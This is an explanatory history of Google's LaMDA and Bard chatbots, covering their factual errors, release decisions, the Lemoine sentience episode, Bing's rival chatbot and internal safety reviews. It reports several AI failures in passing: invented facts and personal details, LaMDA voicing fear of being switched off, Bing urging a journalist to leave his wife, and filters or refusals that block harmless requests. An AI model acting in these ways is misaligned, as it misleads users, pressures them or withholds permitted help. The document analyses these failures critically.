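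LaMDA's progress was also limited to simple questions of fact. In one conversation it correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. The user then asked how many apples would remain if someone had 184,624 and gave away 18,371. LaMDA answered 164,292, when the correct number is 166,253. When the user reworded the question, it answered that six apples would remain and linked to a homework-help website. Under the paper's definition of citation accuracy, that link counts in LaMDA's favour even though the answer was wrong. LaMDA had a calculator, but the model first had to work out that the question called for a subtraction and type it in.

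In another conversation, a user asked when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA replied, with a link, that there was no evidence he ever had, and it gave the same answer when the user repeated the question. The user then asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA contradicted its earlier replies by saying he had brought back rock samples from the moon.

Links can also make such mistakes more persuasive. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. They also saw a risk in their training method, which rewarded the model for finding references that would convince raters, even if those references gave a one-sided picture of the evidence.

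## 2021 and 2022: why Google demonstrated LaMDA but did not release it

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced LaMDA on 18 May 2021 at I/O, the company's annual developer conference, eight months before Thoppilan and colleagues published these results. He presented two sample conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. The Next Web (2021) found the effect "eerily anthropomorphic". The aeroplane called the user "my good friend", and Pluto complained that it was an under-appreciated planet.

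Google promoted LaMDA for its open-ended conversation. In a post on Google's blog (2021), Pichai wrote that the model "is designed to converse on any topic". A student could ask about Pluto and then about making paper aeroplanes without anyone retraining the model. Pichai looked forward to adding conversation to Search, Google Assistant (the company's voice assistant) and Workspace (its office software).

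In its announcement of the same day, Google wrote that fine-tuning had already made LaMDA's replies much more sensible and specific, but that it was still investigating how to make replies that "aren't just compelling but correct". Pichai also admitted that the model "doesn't get everything right", according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

The announcement gave an example of a good reply. Someone mentions starting guitar lessons, and the other speaker answers, "My mom has a vintage Martin that she loves to play." Google presented this as something a person might say, and it is both sensible and specific. If LaMDA said it, however, it would be false, because a program has no mother. A model that learns to give such replies learns to make up personal details about itself.

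### The researchers who wanted a release

Some of LaMDA's developers thought Google should let the public use it. Daniel De Freitas had begun building chatbots at Google as a side project, and Noam Shazeer joined him. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind LaMDA and most other language models. He told the investment firm a16z that the chatbot became an "internal viral sensation."

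*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Fox Business, reports that by early 2021 the two were pressing for a release of their program, which could debate philosophy and make up puns about cows and horses. They wanted Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and add it to Google Assistant, according to Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*. Executives refused both requests. They had already turned down a limited release of Meena, saying it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness.

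De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The LaMDA paper, published soon afterwards, lists them as authors, with a note that they did the work while at Google. They later returned to Google to work on the Gemini models, as *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports.

Shazeer said he left because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". An invented fact does little damage when people talk to a chatbot for entertainment, and Character.AI could present its characters as fiction. But Google was planning to put LaMDA into Search and Assistant, where people ask questions because they want the answer. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether to release LaMDA even if they agreed on how often it was wrong.

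### The *Stochastic Parrots* dispute

Google was also in a public dispute about the risks of language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper on those risks with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues that large models are expensive to train and pick up biases that are hard to find. It also argues that they can mislead people, because they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning and readers then supply the meaning themselves.

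Gebru says the paper had passed Google's internal review before a vice president told her that product leaders and others had judged it unacceptable. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked for an explanation and wrote that without one she would plan to resign after a transition period. On 2 December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of research, defended the company's decision and said the paper ignored too much relevant research.

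It is hard to show that this dispute delayed LaMDA, because Google had already kept Meena from the public months earlier. The dispute probably made any launch more delicate, since critics could now cite a warning from Google's own staff. It also casts some doubt on the idea that Google held back purely out of concern for users, because a company with that motive had reason to welcome research on the risks. Thoppilan and colleagues did cite the paper a year later, in a list of studies of bias.

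### A chatbot that talked only about dogs

Thoppilan and colleagues gave reasons in the LaMDA paper for not releasing the model as it stood. Besides measuring gaps in safety and groundedness, they reported that LaMDA might repeatedly promise to answer a question later, try to end a conversation too soon or make up details about the user. They called their work "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'", from which developers could eventually build finished versions for specific uses. They suggested that the required level of safety and groundedness could differ between uses.

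Google took that approach with its first public version. At I/O on 11 May 2022, Pichai (2022) announced LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen, an app in which people could try it. Thousands of Google employees had already used LaMDA, and Pichai said their testing had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies, but gave no figures. He warned that the model might still produce such replies.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president, wrote in *Understanding the world through language* (2022) that the company would open the AI Test Kitchen app to "small groups of people gradually". The first groups, in the United States, got access at the end of August, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen* (2022). They had to join a waiting list and, for the first few weeks, needed an Android phone.

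The app had three demonstrations. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. Pichai's examples included the bottom of the Mariana Trench and a planet made of ice cream. In "List It", the user gave a goal or topic and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" was an open conversation, but only about dogs. If Pichai brought up cricket, the model steered the conversation back to dogs.

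A year earlier, Google had advertised LaMDA's ability to move from one topic to any other. The dog conversation tested whether LaMDA could be kept to one topic. Pichai presented this as a research problem, because a chatbot that teaches a subject is of little use if it keeps changing the subject. The restriction was also a safety measure. If someone asks a dog chatbot about chest pains or an election, it should reply about dogs, which doesn't help the person but is much less dangerous than bad medical advice.

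The limits did less for accuracy, because a model can stay on the subject of dogs and still be wrong about them. Errors in all three tasks were unlikely to matter much, though, since nobody relies on, for example, a description of an ice-cream planet.

When the app reached New Zealand in October, Google (2022) reported that specialist testers had tried to make LaMDA misbehave and found that it sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not tell them from hostile ones containing the same terms. It also stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. Google added filters for hateful, violent, sexual and illegal content and for personal information, and wrote that these measures had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

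Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Most people can recognise an offensive reply, but to mark one as untrue they have to know the right answer or look it up. These ratings were therefore likely to miss the plausible errors that worried Google most.

### Blake Lemoine

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. He told the *Washington Post* that it resembled "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics" (Fortune, 2023). Lemoine based his claim on the model's own words, and compiled transcripts of nine conversations with it, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*. In one of them, LaMDA described itself as a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off.

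A Google spokesperson said there was no evidence for the claim and "lots of evidence against it". The company put Lemoine on leave for breaking confidentiality. He had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of a congressional committee about what he considered Google's unethical treatment of the model. Google dismissed him in July. Most researchers who commented rejected his claim, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts", as Fortune recounted in April 2023.

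The transcripts are weak evidence that LaMDA had experiences, because it would probably have produced such statements either way. It had learned from an enormous number of conversations between people, who talk about their rights and fears. Google had also shown it complaining in the role of Pluto, so it could express feelings that belonged only to a character.

The Mount Everest test is even more telling, because LaMDA sometimes slipped out of the role and referred to the mountain in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues thought this happened because its training text mostly shows "people acting as people (and not as mountains)". If so, LaMDA played a person by default. A model's description of itself can't settle whether it is sentient when its training would lead to the same description either way. None of this proves that a language model cannot be sentient, and the philosopher Nick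 Bostrom pointed out at the time that there are no agreed criteria for deciding.

Five months before Lemoine went public, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people attribute a personality to systems that talk like humans and bring social expectations to them, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They worried mainly that someone might misuse this tendency to deceive or manipulate people. Lemoine, however, became convinced that LaMDA was sentient through ordinary conversation, without anyone trying to deceive him. He was an engineer who already knew that LaMDA was a computer program, so he would have learned nothing new from a notice saying so.

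The controversy was awkward for Google, which had introduced LaMDA by having it speak as a planet. The features that made that demonstration appealing, such as the first-person voice, the moods and the friendly forms of address, were also likely to make users believe the model was sentient. According to the *Journal*, executives had been considering a public release of LaMDA and decided against it after the controversy. AI Test Kitchen still opened in August. Google had announced its dogs-only conversation before Lemoine spoke out, so the restriction was not a response to him, but it left users little room to ask about the model's inner life.

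### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Unlike AI Test Kitchen, it let users ask about almost anything. That December, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* described how users had it write recipes and check computer code, and how some asked it questions they might otherwise have typed into Google.

At a staff meeting in mid-December, first reported by CNBC, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk" (The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022)). Dean said that Google wanted to put language models into products where people would notice them, but that until then it had mostly used them "under the covers". Search, for example, used them to recognise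 when someone might need personal help and to direct that person to a suitable organisation. A mistake there could lead to a poor suggestion, but the model wasn't writing an answer in Google's name.

Dean also warned that models will "make stuff up" when they are unsure, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022). The two executives feared that such mistakes would damage people's trust in Google's other products. The same false answer would harm Google more than OpenAI because, as BGR wrote in its account of the meeting, Google needs people to trust its results. Large companies also remembered Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that was producing racist messages within a day.

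Cost was a further obstacle. In February 2023 the analyst Dexter Thillien told Fortune that ChatGPT was too expensive to run, and too inaccurate, to pose a serious threat to Google's search business. LaMDA would have been expensive too, as a rough calculation shows. A model like this performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every piece of text it writes, so the largest LaMDA needed about 274 billion. Assume that a reply is 50 pieces long and that the model writes 16 candidates:

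274 billion × 50 × 16 ≈ 219 trillion operations per reply

During training, each of LaMDA's chips performed about 69.5 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take a little over three seconds to generate the candidates for one reply. A trillion replies a year would keep about 100,000 chips running continuously, roughly 100 times as many as Google used to train the model. This estimate excludes reading the conversation, rating the candidates and searching for evidence. But Google could have reduced the cost by generating fewer candidates or using a smaller model, and the version of LaMDA it later chose for Bard was, in Pichai's words, "lightweight and efficient". Cost is a good reason not to put the largest LaMDA into every search, but it doesn't explain why Google refused a small public demonstration, where a waiting list would have limited the number of users.

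Some people who knew LaMDA thought that Google had wasted a lead. Mustafa Suleyman, who is named in the LaMDA paper's acknowledgments and later ran Microsoft's AI division, called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*). Lemoine told TheWrap that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT". Outsiders couldn't check these claims because they had only the three demonstrations. The paper's own examples give some reason to doubt them, since they include a subtraction error and a false link between Yuri Gagarin and moon rocks.

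Google's internal response to ChatGPT was more urgent than its executives' calm remarks suggested. ChatGPT's launch reportedly set off a "code red" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Google also sought help from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cited a *New York Times* report that Google planned to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT came out.

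### Safety, reputation or business

That timing makes it hard to believe that a fixed safety standard was all that had held LaMDA back. If it had been, a rival's launch would not have changed the release date or given Google a reason to shorten its reviews. But the haste doesn't prove that Google's earlier concern was a pretence. Once the public could use ChatGPT, keeping LaMDA private prevented less harm, so even someone who cared only about safety might have changed their mind about releasing it. Google had done real work on filters and testing, and some outsiders thought its caution was sincere. The novelist Robin Sloan, who had tried a LaMDA writing tool, told Fortune he believed Google was being "thoughtful and cautious".

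The business explanation is that a chatbot would have hurt the income from search advertising. TheWrap argued that even a perfectly accurate chatbot would have caused this problem, because advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation. Search Engine Land, summarising the *Journal*, wrote that executives feared for a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. They also worried that publishers would object to losing visitors. These fears are a plausible reason for keeping LaMDA out of Search. They explain less well why Google also kept Meena from the public and the later chatbot out of Assistant, where far less advertising money was at stake.

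Concern for its reputation is the best-supported explanation for Google's delay, because people on both sides of the argument named it. Pichai and Dean used it to defend the delay, and Shazeer gave it as his reason for leaving. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, also told TheWrap that Google thinks a lot about what could damage its reputation. These statements are not perfect evidence, since the executives were justifying a past decision to anxious employees and Shazeer was explaining why he had founded a competitor. But the executives and Shazeer gave much the same account despite having opposite reasons to distort it.

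Concern for safety and concern for reputation often lead to the same decision, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is bad for both users and Google. Telling the two motives apart requires cases where they conflict. Suppose LaMDA gives one user slightly wrong advice about a medicine, which harms the user but never reaches the news, and tells another a crude joke about a senator, which harms nobody but is widely reported. Reviewers would worry more about the medical advice if their main concern was safety, and more about the joke if it was Google's reputation.

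Google's internal reviews from 2020 to 2022 would show which kind of failure mattered more, whether anyone had set a score that LaMDA had to reach before release, and whether the people deciding had a forecast of lost advertising revenue.

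## February and March 2023: Bard is announced and launched as an experiment beside Search

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT set off its "code red". In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) called Bard an experimental service that "draws on information from the web to provide fresh, high-quality responses". Google opened it first to "trusted testers" and planned to open it to the public within weeks. Pichai suggested asking Bard to explain the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, or to name the best strikers in football "right now". Both requests depend on recent facts, which a language model can't supply reliably from its training text alone.

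Bard ran on a "much smaller" version of LaMDA. Pichai didn't give its size, but he explained that it needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. The smallest version of LaMDA had scored far lower on groundedness than the largest, even after fine-tuning, which suggests that Google gave up some accuracy to reach more users. We can't infer Bard's accuracy from those scores, because its model may have been bigger than the smallest LaMDA and Google had had a year to improve it.

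In the same post, Pichai wrote that Search would soon show generated summaries of several points of view for questions "where there's no one right answer". His example was whether the piano or the guitar is easier to learn and how much practice each needs, which he contrasted with a quick factual question, how many keys a piano has. Starting with such questions looks cautious, since there is no single fact to get wrong, but a summary can still misreport what guitarists think. A reader would find that harder to notice than a wrong number of piano keys.

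### Microsoft puts its chatbot inside Bing

The next day, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing. Microsoft (2023) described it as search, browsing and chat in "one unified experience". Users could type a question and get ordinary results with a written answer in a sidebar, or switch to a conversation. The model came from OpenAI and, according to Microsoft, was more powerful than ChatGPT. Like Bard, the new Bing began with a limited group of users and a waiting list.

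As Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* explains, a system called Prometheus chose search queries, ran them through Bing and gave the results to the chatbot's model. This let the chatbot answer questions about recent events and link to its sources. LaMDA's developers had built something similar, though their model drafted an answer before searching.

Microsoft had much less to lose from changing its search page. In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), finance chief Amy Hood described the company as "a very small share player" in search. Phil Ockenden, her colleague, told investors that each percentage point Microsoft gained in the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue. He admitted that the new answers would cost more to serve, but expected revenue from extra users to more than make up for it.

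The same arithmetic looked worse for Google. An analyst on the call cited OpenAI's estimate of "a couple of cents per query" and Microsoft's figure of 10 billion searches a day worldwide. At two cents each, those searches would cost $200 million a day, or about $73 billion a year. Google, as the dominant search engine, would pay most of that, mainly for users it already had. Hood replied that such costs fall with scale, so the total is better read as a rough ceiling at early 2023 prices. It still helps explain why Google wanted a small model and a separate website.

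The chatbot Microsoft put inside Bing also behaved oddly in long conversations, likening one journalist to Hitler and urging another to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Google had seen all this before it opened Bard to the public.

### The telescope error

Google advertised Bard on Twitter on 6 February with a short animation, which Pichai also used in his post. In it, a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they can tell their nine-year-old about. Bard replies with three points. The first two, about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies more than 13 billion years old, were correct, according to *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* (Howell, 2023). The third was that the telescope "took the very first pictures of a planet outside our own solar system" (quoted in *Google's Bard AI Chatbot Shares False Photo 'Fact'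 in its Debut*, PetaPixel, 2023).

The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, 2M1207b, in 2004. The Webb telescope, which launched in December 2021, has also photographed such planets, but by then other telescopes had been doing so for years.

Bard's mistake may have come from a misreading of a NASA headline, though nobody outside Google can confirm this. In September 2022 NASA (2022) published a post titled "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". "Its" means that the image was Webb's first; other telescopes had taken such images before. Fox News' *NASA's James Webb releases first direct image of a planet* dropped this distinction and called the picture the "first-ever direct image" of a planet outside the solar system. Bard made the same error. Retrieving the Fox News article and linking to it would not have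 prevented the error, because the article supported it.

Astronomers noticed the error quickly. BGR's *Bard, Google's New AI Chatbot, Gave The Wrong Answer* reproduces messages that one of them, Grant Tremblay, posted on 7 February. He named the 2004 observation and added that ordinary Google Search gave the right answer, so one search would have exposed the mistake. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, shortly before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. By then, the error had been in Google's advertisement for two days.

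Alphabet's shares fell 7.68% the same day, from $107.64 at Tuesday's close to $99.37 at Wednesday's, after dropping as low as $98.04, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). The fall reduced the company's market value by about $100 billion.

The evidence for blaming that loss on one wrong sentence, as many headlines did, is weak because several pieces of bad news reached investors together. A Reuters report carried by Dawn also blamed the Paris event, which "failed to dazzle", and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had shown its new Bing the day before. Alphabet's shares had also risen 15% since the start of the year, so investors had recent gains to lose. Pixel Envy's *Google’s Bard Flubs Answer in Marketing Materials* doubted that the error explained the fall.

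The timing doesn't show whether the error caused the fall in the share price. Tremblay had corrected the claim in public before Wednesday's trading began, but few investors follow astronomers on Twitter, and the Reuters story and the Paris event came on the same day. A mistake about a telescope could hardly have reduced Google's future profits by itself, but it may have mattered as a sign that the company was rushing and that its chatbot couldn't yet be trusted with the kind of question people bring to Google. The evidence supports little more than Liedtke's (2023) statement, in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, that the error "contributed to" the fall.

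*A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) quotes a Google spokesperson, who said the mistake showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. The testing could improve later answers, but it doesn't explain why nobody had checked three sentences that Google chose to advertise.

### "Bard is not search"

At a company meeting on 2 March, one Google employee called Bard's first demonstration "demoralizing". Another said that models like Bard are good at producing human-sounding text but bad at making sure it is factual, and asked why their first big use should be Search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the product, answered, "Bard is not search." He described it as a "creative companion" but added, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." Mollman (2023), in *Google’s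 head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, recounts the exchange from CNBC's report.

Krawczyk's description differed from the one Google gave in February, when its advertisement showed a parent asking for facts about astronomy and Pichai promised fresh information from the web. A month later the company was stressing imagination and curiosity, which better suited what the model could do. Someone who wants ten themes for a child's party can quickly discard the bad ones, but a parent who asks about a telescope usually doesn't know the answer and so can't easily spot a mistake.

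The launch post of 21 March kept the new emphasis. Hsiao and Collins called Bard "a direct interface to an LLM" (a large language model), telling users that they were talking to the prediction program itself, without a search engine to confirm what it wrote. They also called it "a complementary experience to Google Search", a sign to users, and perhaps to investors, that Google did not mean Bard to replace its page of links and advertisements. Bard had its own web address and carried no advertising.

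Accounts differ on whether Bard looked anything up. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of an *MIT Technology Review* article, says that it did not and that the model generated everything it returned. But Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot*, citing the *New York Times*, says Bard drew on more recent information from the web than ChatGPT could. The Verge also understood Bard to be connected to Google's search results. The simplest explanation consistent with these accounts is that Bard had some access to fresh information but did not search the web and cite sources for each answer as Bing did.

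Bard seldom showed users a source. Search Engine Roundtable, a website about the search industry, collected launch-day tests in which most replies had no links. The research version of LaMDA had given a web address in about two-thirds of the replies that needed one, so Bard was worse in this respect. When the website's editor asked Bard why it had given no links, it replied that it had not taken the answer from a specific web address. That reply is poor evidence of how Bard worked, because a model's account of itself is generated text like any other.

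### Drafts, a search button and a limit on conversation

Bard usually offered three versions of each reply, which Google called drafts, and the user could switch between them. Hsiao and Collins presented this as a way to pick "the best starting point". Krawczyk gave a second reason in the interview reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch: "There's the sense of authoritativeness when you only see one example." LaMDA had also written many candidate replies, but the program picked one and hid the rest, whereas Bard left part of that choice to the user.

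Comparing Bard's drafts can reveal when the model is guessing. In the invented ZZ plant example, the model has a 60% chance of giving the right scientific name and a 30% chance of giving the wrong one. If Bard writes each draft independently, all three would contain the same wrong name only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and about three times in four at least two drafts would differ, which would warn anyone who compared them. But if the model had learned from misleading text to give the wrong name 90% of the time, all three drafts would agree on it in 73% of cases (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Comparing drafts therefore does little to expose a mistake the model has learned thoroughly, which may be what happened with the telescope.

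Early tests showed both the use and the limits of this. A reporter for the Associated Press asked for a short story about Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. A jury had convicted her on four counts, acquitted her on four and failed to agree on three. *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) reported that one of Bard's drafts had her convicted on every charge, while another gave the four convictions correctly but left out the acquittals. A reader who compared the two would know something was wrong, but not which draft to believe. The Verge asked about the maximum load of a particular washing machine and got three different answers, all wrong. When The Verge asked again, Bard gave the right figure, but a user would have needed the machine's manual to recognise it.

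Each reply had a "Google it" button under it. The button suggested search queries and opened Search in a new tab, so the user could check what Bard had written. Krawczyk demonstrated this with an invitation to his child's birthday party. Bard had filled in the street address of a gym that he often drove past, and he used the button to confirm the address.

The button worked well in that demonstration because Krawczyk already knew he needed to check the address. A false statement that looks ordinary gives the user no reason to click. The button also opened a new search, whose results might not contain the claim, whereas a citation would have pointed to a page that was supposed to support it. One early user asked Bard for a handyman in a San Francisco postcode, clicked the button and found completely different businesses in Search. The button benefited Google commercially by sending people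 back to Search, where the company sells advertisements.

Google also limited how many exchanges a user could have in one conversation. It kept the number secret, but planned to set it low and adjust it later. The limit reduced the risk of one strange turn influencing every later reply. Many of Bing's worst replies had come at the end of long sessions. The limit did not make first answers more accurate, and most searches consist of only one question.

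Bard refused to answer some questions, including how to make a Molotov cocktail and how to spot signs of cancer. "Bard is not a doctor," Krawczyk said. When a user asked about the symptoms of strep throat, Bard declined to answer, while Bing answered and cited sources. Refusing medical questions withholds information that any health website provides, but it also avoids giving bad advice to people who may be ill and unable to judge it.

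### The warnings

Google told new users in a window that Bard was an experiment and would not always get everything right. Below the text box, it warned that Bard "may display inaccurate or offensive information that doesn't represent Google's views". On its FAQ page, it advised people to double-check the replies. Bard repeated the message in conversation, and Liedtke found it "quite forthcoming about its unreliability".

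Hsiao and Collins went further and deliberately printed one of Bard's mistakes, a false scientific name for the ZZ plant. Google had also published an error six weeks earlier, but without noticing it. The ZZ plant example was a useful warning, though about as mild as Google could have chosen, because misnaming a houseplant harms nobody.

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller list of limits in *An overview of Bard* (2023). He explained that a model that predicts the next word cannot fully distinguish true information from false, and warned that gaps and stereotypes in the training text can reappear in the replies. He also wrote that Bard might seem to have opinions or emotions, because it had learned from the language people use about their own experience. His list also included safety filters that could block reasonable requests and let bad ones through, and users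 who would deliberately try to get around them.

Bard expressed apparent feelings in a test by the Associated Press. Asked about the band Wet Leg, it replied that it had been listening to their first album "a lot lately", and it named its two favourite songs. LaMDA's developers had accepted such remarks as part of an improvised personality. After Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, Google had a reason to treat them as a defect, and Manyika listed them as one.

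Bard was otherwise tamer than Bing. A Google employee told Vox that it was "definitely more dull" and that nobody had managed to make it say "unhinged things", though it would still make false statements. Google's precautions had reduced the failures most likely to make headlines more than ordinary factual errors.

### What employees told Bloomberg

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in April and reprinted by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. Before the launch, Google had asked employees to try Bard, and one concluded that it was "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving were likely to cause "serious injury or death". In February an employee posted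 a message that began, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

The report also says that Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told a meeting in December 2022 that some categories, such as child safety, still required 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Google was therefore prepared to relax some of its standards after ChatGPT. Bloomberg gives no required score for factual accuracy, although inaccuracy was the main complaint about Bard.

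In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

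Gennai disputed that she had decided alone, but she didn't deny in her statement that reviewers had advised against the launch, so the two accounts only partly conflict. If both are accurate, reviewers identified serious risks, and executives saw them but judged that safeguards and warnings were enough. Whether this counts as overruling a safety team or as normal management depends partly on how much Bard changed between the evaluation and the launch, which neither side described.

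The rest calls for some caution. Most of the critics were anonymous, and people who work on safety are more likely than others to object when a company speeds up. The quotations about planes and diving come from tests before the launch, so they don't show that the public version gave the same advice. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But the documents are harder to dismiss than the interviews, and the complaints about errors on simple facts match what reporters found when they tried Bard.

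### A warning and a transfer of work

According to the employees, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company pushed her out in February 2021, had expressed a similar view on the day Bard launched. She told *MIT Technology Review* that the label was "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding responsibility for what goes wrong, and pointed out that Google had worked on LaMDA for years.

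The label "experiment" was still accurate in important ways. Google admitted people gradually, limited what they could do, asked for feedback and changed Bard often in the following months. Its warnings described the product fairly to anyone who read them. Zoubin Ghahramani, then a vice president of research, said Google wanted to encourage people to "confirm things if they're not sure". Google also included a doubtful plant name in its launch post, which suggests that attracting customers was not its only aim.

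But the warnings also left users to catch errors that Google had not managed to catch itself. Suppose that finding a fact in Search takes a minute and reading Bard's answer takes ten seconds. A user who checks every answer in Search spends 70 seconds and would have been faster using Search alone. A user who skips the check saves 50 seconds compared with Search but accepts a risk of unknown size. The qualifier "if they're not sure" doesn't help much either, since confident false answers leave people feeling sure.

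Google was still giving the same advice in July 2023, when Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google in Britain, told the BBC that Bard wasn't really meant for looking up "specific information" and that people should check its answers with Google's search engine. Prakash (2023), in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*, noted that Google acknowledged Bard's "limitations" on its homepage but didn't advise users there to check answers in Search. The "Google it" button implied that advice, and the FAQ page included an instruction to double-check, but many people never open an FAQ page.

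The label therefore warned users honestly, but it also left the checking to them. That was reasonable for drafting and brainstorming, because users can judge an invitation or a list of party themes for themselves, but not for answering factual questions, a use that Google had advertised in February and knew it couldn't prevent. An experiment also normally has a result. Pichai had promised that testing would bring Bard's replies up to "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", but neither he nor Hsiao and Collins said how high the bar was or how close Bard had come to it.

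## April 2023 to February 2024: how Google tried to make Bard more accurate

Fortune reported that a few weeks after Bard opened to the public, Pichai told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem". "Hallucination" is the industry's word for false information that a model makes up. Over the following months Google replaced Bard's model twice. It also let Bard run computer code, compare its answers with search results and look things up in a user's email.

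### Two new models

By 10 May 2023 Google had moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2. In *What’s ahead for Bard*, Hsiao (2023) called PaLM 2 "a far more capable large language model" and said it was better at mathematics, reasoning and coding. Google's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison in *Items tagged bard*, says that the largest PaLM 2 model was "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM model but did better on a variety of tasks. The report attributes the improvement to careful selection of training data and a more efficient design.

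A stronger model makes fewer wrong guesses. In the invented ZZ plant example, a model that gave the right scientific name a probability of 95% instead of 60% would rarely get it wrong. But it would still lack recent information and repeat mistakes common in its training text.

Google made the second change on 6 December 2023, when Bard began using a version of Gemini Pro for requests in English. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) reported that in tests before the release, Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on six of eight standard benchmarks. TechCrunch pointed out that GPT-3.5 was more than a year old, so Google seemed to be catching up. Hsiao also wrote, without giving figures, that outside raters preferred Bard to the leading free alternatives in blind comparisons.

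Google's technical paper *Gemini* (2023) reports that, on difficult requests containing several instructions, a version of PaLM 2 followed 59.5% of the individual instructions and Gemini with the Pro model followed 77.8%. The paper also compares responses to a request for a credible-looking web page saying that the Earth is flat. An earlier Bard, running on PaLM 2, wrote the page and explained how to make it persuasive, while the newer system objected and pointed to the evidence. Google chose that example, and following instructions is a different skill from getting facts right, so the results reveal little about how often Bard's ordinary answers were true.

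An outside evaluation, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), found that Gemini Pro did worse than OpenAI's models on longer and more complex questions. In one kind of puzzle, Alice, Bob and Claire each buy a book and then swap books several times. Gemini Pro often gave wrong answers about who had which book.

### Running code for arithmetic

A few lines of code can follow those swaps without a mistake. Google had begun using code for such tasks on 7 June 2023, with a technique it called "implicit code execution". Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023), in *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning*, explained that Bard picks out requests that might benefit from computation, writes and runs a program in the background without being asked, and uses the result in its reply.

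One of Google's examples asks for the prime factors of 15,683,615. The last digit shows that 5 is a factor, but the other factors are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. A program can find the answer, 5 × 151 × 20,773, by trying one divisor after another. LaMDA had used a calculator in a similar way, but a program can also repeat steps, sort lists and reverse the letters of a word.

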